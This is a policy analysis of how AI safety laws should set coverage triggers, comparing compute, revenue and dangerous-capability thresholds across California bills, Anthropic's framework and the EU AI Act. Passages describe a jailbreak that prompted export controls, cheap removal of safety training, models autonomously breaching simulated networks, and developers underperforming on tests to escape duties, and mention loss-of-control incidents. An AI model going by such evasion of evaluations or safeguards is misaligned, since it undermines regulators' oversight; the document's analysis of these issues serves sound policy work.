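A relative threshold rises automatically as the largest training run grows. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator identifies the largest model trained so far, and for the next three months the rule covers every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. A threshold of about a third of the largest run would cover 6 to 8 models a year, and one of about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24.

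These numbers are stable partly because Kumar and Manning assumed that developers would keep dividing compute among larger and smaller models in the same proportions. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their estimate for 2024 is 31, because GPT-4o, the largest model in their data that year, was no larger than the largest model of 2023. A relative threshold would cover more models whenever the largest runs stopped growing and other developers caught up.

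The main drawback of a relative threshold is that it exempts increasingly capable models. Suppose the largest run today used 10^27 operations, the largest run grows fourfold each year, and the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated. The last column of this table shows how much compute a developer would need today to match a model trained at the threshold.

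| | Largest run | Threshold at a tenth | Equivalent compute with today's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| In one year | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| In two years | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

Within a year, a developer could train a model as capable as today's largest and still be exempt. Within two years, exempt models could be much more capable than any that exist now. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would also stop covering models as capable as today's largest, but only after about 27 months.

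How much this matters depends on the harm the law is meant to prevent. Kumar and Manning note that the choice of threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus does not become safer when better models are released. With hacking, the risk from an older model may fall, because defenders may have used newer models to fix the flaws it could exploit. So a relative threshold makes more sense for a duty to tell the government what the newest models can do than for a duty to prevent misuse of dangerous ones.

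A relative threshold is also hard for developers to apply. A company's duties would depend on a rival's training run, and most leading developers keep their compute totals secret. The regulator would have to collect the figures and announce a threshold, but anyone could multiply that number by ten to learn how much compute the leader had used. Rounding the threshold would make the leader's total harder to work out exactly. The law would also have to specify which date counts, because a long training run could be above the threshold when it starts and below it when it ends.

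### Regulating companies instead of models

A lawmaker can also keep a low threshold and spare small developers by adding a company-size test. Some supporters of company-based rules would regulate the company instead of each model. A company's security, its use of unreleased models and its treatment of staff who raise concerns affect all its models. A law that covers the company can also cover its efficient and distilled models without anyone having to calculate their training compute.

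Company size is also easier to check than training compute, because companies already keep accounts of their revenue and spending, and auditors know how to examine them.

A company's revenue alone is a poor measure of danger. A supermarket chain can have more revenue than an AI laboratory, so the law still needs something that ties the company to advanced AI, and lawmakers have generally used training compute. A revenue test also takes effect late. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up that released its first successful model in January 2026 and earned $2 billion by December would not become a large frontier developer until January 2027.

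Which developers a law exempts depends on how it combines its compute and revenue tests. Under SB 53, developers that meet the compute test have basic duties, and those that also have revenue above $500 million have additional, heavier ones. If a law instead requires developers to meet both tests before any duties apply, those that fail either test are exempt.

### Anthropic's proposal

The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation.

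The compute threshold is ten times lower than California's, and the spending test would cover some laboratories that earn little. Counting only AI revenue excludes companies that earn their money elsewhere, but the framework doesn't explain how to decide, for example, how much of a search engine's advertising revenue comes from AI. It also doesn't mention affiliates, whose revenue SB 53 includes, so a statute based on it would need a rule to stop companies from splitting up to avoid coverage.

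A covered developer would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would also have to publish a safety framework, certify each year that it had followed the framework, and engage an independent evaluator. Every six months it would publish a risk report on all the models it offers outside the company and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally.

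A covered laboratory that offered customers a small distilled model trained with 10^24 operations would apparently have to include it in that report. The other duties mostly concern "covered models", a term the framework doesn't define precisely. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a shorter summary, limits all the rules to models above 10^25 operations, which would exempt the distilled model. A legislature that wanted to cover a laboratory's small models would have to say so in the statute.

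Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and a company spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A broader option in the framework would have let an agency seek limits on any model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards.

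The draft bill would also override some state laws. Under the framework, this was acceptable only if Congress passed rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

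### Does 10^25 reach start-ups?

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected instead that the bill would cover too many companies. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but thought that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he said the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used for leading models. He added that smaller firms and independent developers would find the costs harder to bear than large laboratories would.

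His figure for the leading models is plausible, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that two models would exceed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. But a model trained with a hundredth of the compute can be much closer to the leaders in capability than that ratio suggests. The leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025 were trained with less than half of 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by only about three months on average.

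The size conditions in Anthropic's framework largely address his point about start-ups. In 2024 Clark estimated that a 10^25 training run would cost about $10.4 million, including an allowance for failures, and a 10^26 run about $104 million. A start-up that could only just afford the smaller run would be far below both size limits. It would have to spend nearly 100 times that run's cost every year to reach the spending limit. If the bill contains the framework's conditions, as the spokesperson's statement implies, it would not apply to independent developers or ordinary start-ups.

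Sacks has a stronger case about the longer term. If computing prices halve every two years, the run that cost $10.4 million in 2024 will cost about $2.6 million in 2028. Almost any software company with $500 million in AI revenue could then afford to train a model above 10^25. The revenue limit would rise only with inflation, however fast the AI industry grew, so the law could eventually cover many established companies with unremarkable models. Those companies would still not make up most of Silicon Valley, and Anthropic's proposed yearly review could lead to higher limits.

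Clark, whose company Anthropic now proposes a threshold of 10^25, predicted in 2024 that the EU's identical threshold would cover far more companies than regulators expected, because many had already spent more than $10 million on a training run. The AI Act applies its threshold to companies of any size, so Sacks's objection applies more to that law than to Anthropic's proposal.

### Whom the size conditions exempt

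The same conditions would exempt some developers that a regulator has good reason to watch. Suppose a firm with $30 million in revenue and a research budget of $60 million trains a strong model with 3 × 10^25 operations and publishes its parameters. Under Anthropic's framework, the firm would not have to report a serious accident or test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the firm offered the model in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission and carry out all the systemic-risk duties.

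The exemption is more serious when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Open release also tends to bring in less revenue than selling access, because people can run the model without paying the developer. A revenue test is therefore especially likely to exempt developers whose mistakes are hard to undo.

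The spending test would bring in only the largest of these firms. At Clark's prices, $1 billion would pay for more than nine training runs of 10^26 operations. A laboratory could spend $800 million a year, sell nothing, and train one of the world's strongest models without being covered. If training took more than 10^26 operations, the laboratory would still have to meet SB 53's basic duties.

Lawmakers might accept this gap because regulators would usually have seen a new capability in a covered model first. But regulators still wouldn't know which small firm had released it, or with what safeguards. A better compromise would be to require small developers above the compute threshold to take a few inexpensive steps, such as notifying the regulator and publishing a summary of their safety tests, and to require independent evaluation only from large companies.

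### Who may change the threshold

These figures will all become outdated, so a law also needs a way to change them. In California, only a new statute can change the threshold. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year but can only advise the legislature.

According to AGORA's text of SB 53, the department should aim for a definition of a frontier model that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and a definition of a large frontier developer that applies to well-resourced companies. The department must consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also consider thresholds used elsewhere, and follow a federal definition if one suits the law's purposes.

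If "frontier" means the models trained with the most compute, these instructions suggest a higher threshold. The largest training runs are now near 10^27 operations, so the current threshold of 10^26 already covers models trained with far less compute. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly presents the review as a remedy for "scope creep", the gradual spread of the law to more developers as training runs grow. The Reason Foundation commentary *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also argues that the law's value depends on whether the state keeps updating its definition of the frontier.

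But if "frontier" means the most capable models, increasingly efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold. The statute doesn't define the word, so the department could recommend a change in either direction. Raising the threshold would leave fewer models to supervise, while lowering it would cover more of the capable models that California now exempts.

A new statute can take about a year to pass and come into force. Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect the following January. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by almost two-thirds in a year. If an important advance came just after one of the department's reports, the next report would be a year away, and a statute based on it might take another year. After those two years, the same capability would need only an eighth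 as much compute as it did at the start.

A regulator that can change the threshold could act faster than a legislature, but it may leave the threshold unchanged, as the European Commission appears to have done so far. There are also good reasons to leave the decision to elected legislators, since lowering the threshold tenfold can triple the number of covered models, and the companies affected need to know in advance what the law will require.

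Anthropic's framework recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion, but doesn't make clear whether the agency could change the numbers. A legislature could let an agency move the threshold within a fixed range, such as 10^25 to 10^26, after a public consultation. The agency should also be able to change any cost or revenue conditions, which SB 1047 did not allow.

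### AB 1

On 7 December 2026, before the department's first report, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who strongly supports the bill, reports in *RTFB* (2026) that it would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. Washenko also reports, in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026), that it would extend the state's rules to more companies.

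The bill would also change the size test. Some requirements would apply to every frontier developer, but the strongest would apply only to those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary on Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's official website. Laboratories that spend heavily but sell little would then count as large frontier developers.

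AB 1 would also make developers' duties stricter. They would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, and its Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. The bill would also widen the definition of a reportable incident to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. It would therefore address both possible reasons why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach.

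Lowering the threshold would raise the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 24 to 77, according to Kumar and Manning's median estimates. The lower threshold would cover a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, and any Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, though McCandlish did not disclose how many of those there are. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b would still be below it. The change would mainly affect large models trained efficiently and would have little effect on small distilled ones.

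The table applies the current and proposed rules to five imaginary developers. It assumes that each offers its model in both the EU and California, and that the Commission has not designated any model below 10^25.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory: model at 5 × 10^26, $5 billion in AI revenue, $3 billion in frontier research spending | Systemic-risk duties | All duties | Covered | All duties |
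| Laboratory with no sales: model at 2 × 10^26, $800 million in frontier research spending | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties | Exempt | All duties |
| Software company: model at 2 × 10^25, $600 million in AI revenue, $60 million in frontier research spending | Systemic-risk duties | Exempt | Covered | Some duties |
| Small firm with an open model: 3 × 10^25, $30 million in revenue, $60 million in frontier research spending | Systemic-risk duties | Exempt | Exempt | Some duties |
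| Large company whose only model is a distilled one at 10^24 | Basic duties of a general-purpose provider | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Sacks's objection is stronger against AB 1 than against Anthropic's proposal, because a start-up that spent about $10 million on a training run could have duties under the bill whatever its revenue. How burdensome those duties are will therefore matter more than it did under SB 53, whose threshold few start-ups could afford to reach.

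AB 1 would match California's threshold to the EU's, but a company might still need to calculate two totals. If the bill keeps SB 53's counting rule, which, unlike the EU's, doesn't mention synthetic data, the same model could be above 10^25 in Europe and below it in California.

Legislators have time to settle such details. The department's first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027. The new session begins in earnest on 4 January, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026).

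## Writing and running a capability-based trigger

A compute threshold can't distinguish a dangerous small model from the hundreds of harmless ones trained with as much compute. A capability-based trigger could, but two competent testers can get different results from the same model if they choose different tests, or if one of them tries harder. So lawmakers have to settle the details of the test before they attach duties to the result.

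### How test results compare with other thresholds

Governor Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report sorts thresholds by what they measure: the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to make the model (including training compute), the model's test performance, or its impact (such as its number of commercial users). It advises lawmakers to choose a threshold based on the law's purpose. If the aim is to prevent misuse of dangerous skills, the natural threshold is a score on tests of those skills.

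Practical problems can count against the natural choice, and the writers highlight the three in this table.

| | Training compute | Test results | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows the figure | Before training, as an estimate | After training | After release |
| How easy it is to measure | Fairly authoritative methods exist | Experts disagree on which tests to trust | Developers of open models may not know |
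| Whether outsiders can check it | Only if they can monitor the computers used | Yes, by repeating the test | Only through separate market monitoring |

Outsiders can check test results more easily than they can check compute, which matters because companies may not volunteer that a law covers them. Research on an earlier New York AI policy, cited in the report, suggests that a law can fail if each company decides for itself whether it is covered. The report calls thresholds based on risk tests promising but leaves open which tests are trustworthy enough to use.

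Their example from another field is the American limit of 100 parts per million on lead in children's products, which laboratories check. Unlike the amount of lead in a toy, a model's score depends on the tester's skill and budget.

### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

The largest AI companies already use capability thresholds internally. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in which a model that reaches a threshold gets stronger security and tighter release controls.

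Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below Critical. Astra had not yet been released, but its preliminary test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. A law could use the same standard and require developers to take precautions whenever the evidence leaves real doubt. That protects the public better than waiting for proof, although a cautious tester could keep a harmless model covered for a long time.

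The weakness of these frameworks is that the company writes the definition, runs the tests and can revise both. SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force, but only for large frontier developers.

### The June 2026 executive order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, defines a "covered frontier model" without a compute figure. It gave a group of federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above the threshold.

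Developers take part voluntarily and can ask whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

A small model could qualify, because the definition has no condition on size, compute or revenue. But a model that was poor at hacking could not qualify, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train their models on it, but also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is in the right place. A small developer that doesn't ask may never learn that its model would qualify.

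According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The center considers the framework voluntary in name only. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached a similar conclusion, noting that the government had cut off public access to one Anthropic model and that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request.

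### Why the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos to a small group of partners, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it shut both down for everyone.

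Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the department's letter. First, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Second, a regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground depends on a compute total or a test score. The classified tests under the June order were not due until August.

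The factual basis is less certain because the government did not publish its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such private letters as fairly common in export control, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the letter gave no details and that the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

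Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

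Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports another explanation from a senior official, who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns. By that account, the company's conduct mattered as well as the model's abilities. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the jailbreak look minor, but it named the models it had compared, so others could check at least part of its claim.

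The department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

If a law covered any model that could find a software flaw and write code to exploit it, it would cover nearly every model in Anthropic's comparison. The drafter could instead ask how much a model adds to what people can already do. Anthropic is developing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rates jailbreaks partly by how much they add. The scale also rates them by how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover the technique.

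However, when a law compares new models with existing ones, each release raises the baseline for the next, so a long series of small improvements could produce a very dangerous model without any single release triggering the law. A fixed standard avoids this problem. A law could use the comparison for minor findings and also set a fixed level of capability above which a model triggers the law regardless of what existing models can do.

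Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish a control stating the technical parameters that concern it, so that all developers would know the threshold. A customer of Anthropic has asked a court to set the directive aside, arguing that it exceeds the department's authority. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a clear process "grounded in technical facts".

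### Choosing the capability and the test

The term "hacking ability" is too vague for a statute because it covers everything from spotting a known flaw to taking over a company's network. Two evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of test can matter.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". The abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute's newest range, Zero Energy, as a simulated company network with a security design that reviewers had checked and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

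*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, reports more mixed results. Irregular tested the model with challenges on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A law that used Zero Energy would cover GPT-6 Astra, and one that required success on an Elite challenge would exempt it. Both results can be true because a model can be good at moving through a company's network without being able to break the hardest individual targets. OpenAI's definition of Critical lists these two abilities as alternatives, and the institute said its result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

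In Irregular's figures, both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. A drafter who set the threshold at Hard, expecting it to be stricter, might therefore set an easier test. It would be safer to run several existing models on a test first and see which ones a proposed score would cover.

### The cost and setup error of the Zero Energy test

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The median cost was $168, so all 12 runs probably cost around $2,000. Designing the network and interpreting the results requires scarce experts, and the institute consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre when building its harder ranges.

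A setup error in the test gave the model more access at the start than the designers intended. The institute could disclose the error and still report the result as evidence of a rapid advance. If the same result had triggered costly legal duties for a company, its lawyers would have argued that the model passed an easier test than the one in the regulations.

The obvious remedy is to correct the error and repeat the test. This takes little computing power but does take time, so the law should state whether a company has any duties in the meantime. Temporary duties seem reasonable when a model succeeds every time and nobody yet knows how much the error helped.

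A setup error could also make a test too hard, for example by closing the only route through the network. The model would fail and stay exempt, and its developer would have no reason to complain. On most ranges, testers can guard against this by checking that a planned route works. Zero Energy had no planned route, so until a model succeeded, testers couldn't rule out that models were failing only because the network had no way in.

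The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking requests, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. A trigger should still rely on tests run this way, because a developer that escaped the law when its safeguards worked during the test would no longer have any duty to maintain them. The test also had no active defenders, which is a more serious limitation because a real company's security team might notice an attack and stop it.

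### Setting a passing score

The AI Security Institute's earlier cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. A rule triggered by a single complete attack would have covered the model, but one triggered by an average of 24 steps would not have.

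A single success is usually the better standard, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker has an 83% chance of succeeding within five attempts and a 97% chance within ten. A developer that ran the test only once would have a 70% chance of seeing the model fail. The law therefore has to set the number of attempts and require the developer to report all of them.

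After ten failures in a row, a regulator still couldn't confidently rule out a true success rate of 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times running about once in 20 tries. Sixty failures in a row would lower the highest rate that couldn't be ruled out to about 5%. A "cannot rule out" standard therefore means more testing, though at $168 a run, the computing for 60 attempts would cost only about $10,000.

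### Drawing out the model's best performance

A model does better if it has more time, suitable tools and a tester who knows how to use it. On The Last Ones, the institute let models process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and scores were still rising at that limit. A developer that stopped at 10 million would get a lower score from the same model.

The cost of using the full budget varies widely by model. The Decoder reports the institute's figures as about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. A token limit doesn't reflect that difference, so a dollar limit would be closer to what an attacker can do, as long as the regulator updates it when prices change.

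The effort put into testing is the hardest part of a capability-based trigger to regulate, because a developer that wants a low score can try less hard. The institute acknowledged that it may have slightly underestimated open models because it hadn't tuned them for the tests, even though it had no reason to want low scores. A regulator could publish a minimum procedure covering tools, token budget, number of attempts and fine-tuning, then repeat the test on a sample of models to see whether it gets much higher scores than their developers did.

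### Who runs the test

Toh and Jain describe three ways to decide how a law should treat a model. Developers can assess their own models, which is fast, but nobody independently checks the result. Regulators can apply statutory thresholds, which have more authority but are crude and slow to change. Toh and Jain recommend the third option, certification by an independent body such as a national AI safety institute.

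Government testers can evaluate a model without its developer's help if its parameters are public. The UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder reports that, at hacking, the model was far behind leading American models but ahead of other open-weight ones, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. To test a closed model this way, they would need the developer to give them access and switch off the safeguards.

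Independent testing removes the conflict of interest, but qualified staff would still be scarce. It might work for developers to run a standard test and for public testers to repeat it on models that score close to the level that triggers the law. Scores just below that level deserve the most attention, because a developer could have avoided the law's requirements by putting slightly less effort into the test.

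### When a result goes out of date

A model's abilities can change while its name stays the same. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute received a newer saved version, which became the first to complete both of the ranges the institute was then using. A law that required only one test per named model would have relied on the older result.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October 2026, is a clearer case. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on later training, mainly reinforcement learning. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor. No one could have inferred the new score from the old one.

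The score would have been 90.5% if Moonshot hadn't removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The removal reduced the improvement over K3 by about a sixth. This suggests that most of the gain came from more general skills, such as programming, which a developer can't remove without making the product worse.

If the passing score were 85%, the removal would have exempted the model. That could be a good result, because a law should encourage developers to make their models less dangerous. But Moonshot also published the model's parameters in November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune it on the missing material. A regulator should therefore test an open-weight model after trying to restore what the developer removed, much as OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. For a closed model, the score after removal is a better guide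 because the developer controls further training.

The law also needs a rule for when to test again. Requiring a new test before each release and after any large amount of further training would have covered both cases. That rule would still miss improvements from giving an unchanged model better tools, so results should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year or less for tests of hacking ability.

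### When a test becomes too easy

The UK institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, became too easy just as quickly. The leading American models averaged about 76% on it when the two institutes tested Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*.

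Once every leading model gets full marks on a test, the test can't show which is most capable. This is a serious problem for a standard like the AI Act's, which depends on whether a model matches the most advanced ones, but it matters less for a fixed standard. If passing a test shows that a model can do serious harm, a law should cover every model that passes, however many there are.

Replacing the test can also change which models the law covers. GPT-6 Astra scored only 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. If a law set the passing score at 50% and the regulator switched to the new version, the model would become exempt without having changed. The regulator would need to run older models on both versions and choose a new passing score that covers the same ones.

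Open-weight models also soon reach old thresholds. According to The Decoder, they trail the leading closed systems by about seven months on The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute warned that its estimates of the gap don't predict whether open models will match the most recent advances. If they do, a trigger that covered only a few large companies when it passed could apply to many small developers a year later.

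### What to do before any result exists

Test results come too late to trigger duties that start before or during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Those duties need an earlier trigger, and planned compute is the most practical one.

Testing can begin before training ends. If a developer tested its model at 10^25 operations and again each time the total doubled, it would run three more tests before reaching 10^26. The results would give some warning, though a partly trained model may lack skills that appear late or that only fine-tuning brings out. The European Commission accepts forecasts of test results from providers contesting its presumption, but forecasts are better suited to deciding when to test next than to exempting a model.

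### The burden on small developers

Under a purely capability-based trigger, small developers can't know whether the law covers them until they have tested their models. Toh and Jain note that public repositories host millions of models, many of them modified versions of a much smaller number of originals. Requiring a thorough test of each one would be absurd, but exempting small companies would also exempt their dangerous models.

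A quick automated test could reduce the number of models that regulators must examine closely, but most of the models flagged by even a good test would be harmless. Suppose that 5 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and that the test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would flag about 54 models, of which only four or five would be dangerous. Regulators could examine 54 models closely, but not the roughly 50,000 that the same test would flag among a million.

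Most of those models don't need a separate test. If the original developer tested its model with safeguards off and after determined fine-tuning, the result should hold for ordinary modified versions. Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation does not carry over to derivatives, citing researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200. Their argument is strong against a test that relied on safety training but weaker against a test done with safeguards off, because removing them would not change what the tester measured.

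Modifiers would still need to test their models if they added substantial new skills, for instance by fine-tuning on a large collection of hacking problems or on another model's solutions to them. A regulator could offer a free standard test online. The computing would be affordable, at a few dollars or less per attempt for the cheaper models, but the regulator would need to take some care to prevent people from using the service to improve their models' hacking.

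### Letting compute choose which models to test

A two-stage rule avoids most of this burden by using compute to select models and test results to decide their duties. Heim and Koessler's filter works this way, and the AI Act's rebuttable presumption comes close to it. A fuller version might work as follows:

1. A developer that plans to train above the compute threshold notifies the regulator and protects the model from theft.
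2. It tests the model during training and again before using it internally or releasing it, following the regulator's procedure.
3. If the model passes a dangerous-capability test, or the results leave serious doubt, the full duties apply.
4. If the model clearly fails, the developer keeps only a duty to report major changes and test again when the result expires.

If a model must meet both the compute and capability conditions, the rule still misses dangerous models below the compute threshold, because testing can only release models above it from duties. Toh and Jain avoid this by treating compute as a floor. In their proposal, high compute can put a model in a stricter category, but low compute can't keep it out of one if dangerous-capability tests or its degree of autonomy indicate more risk. The drawback is that someone has to test models trained with little compute.

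A more practical addition would be to let the regulator order tests of particular models below the threshold. The regulator would have to state a reason, such as unusually high public scores, an outside tester's findings, or evidence that the developer distilled the model from a covered one, so someone would still have to notice the model first. This power would be easier to use than the European Commission's power to designate a model under the Annex XIII criteria, because officials could act on grounds for suspicion without a complete case.

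### Four invented models under each trigger

These four models show what each choice would mean in practice. The first two pass any reasonable test of dangerous hacking ability.

- **Large and strong:** trained with 5 × 10^26 operations by a company with $5 billion in revenue.
- **Efficient and strong:** trained with 2 × 10^25 operations by a company with $100 million in revenue.
- **Small and distilled:** an 8-billion-parameter model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations by a start-up. It fails a quick test but passes a thorough one, in which the tester fine-tunes it and gives it tools.
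- **Large and weak:** trained with 2 × 10^26 operations by a company with $2 billion in revenue. It fails even the thorough test.

An ideal trigger would cover the first three and exempt the fourth. The distilled model's ability is an assumption about what small models may later be able to do, since even the larger gpt-oss-120b fell short of it in OpenAI's tests. The numbers of new models in 2027 come from Kumar and Manning's median forecasts.

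| Trigger | Large and strong | Efficient and strong | Small and distilled | Large and weak | Errors | Regulator's workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Misses two dangerous models, covers a harmless one | Check compute for about 23 new models |
| Compute above 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Misses one, covers a harmless one | Check compute for about 40 new models |
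| Compute above 10^25 and revenue above $500 million | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Misses two, covers a harmless one | Check compute and accounts for fewer than 40 |
| Quick capability test by every developer | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Misses one | Spot-check results from a very large number of developers |
| Thorough capability test of every model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt | None, if the tests are sound | Unmanageable |
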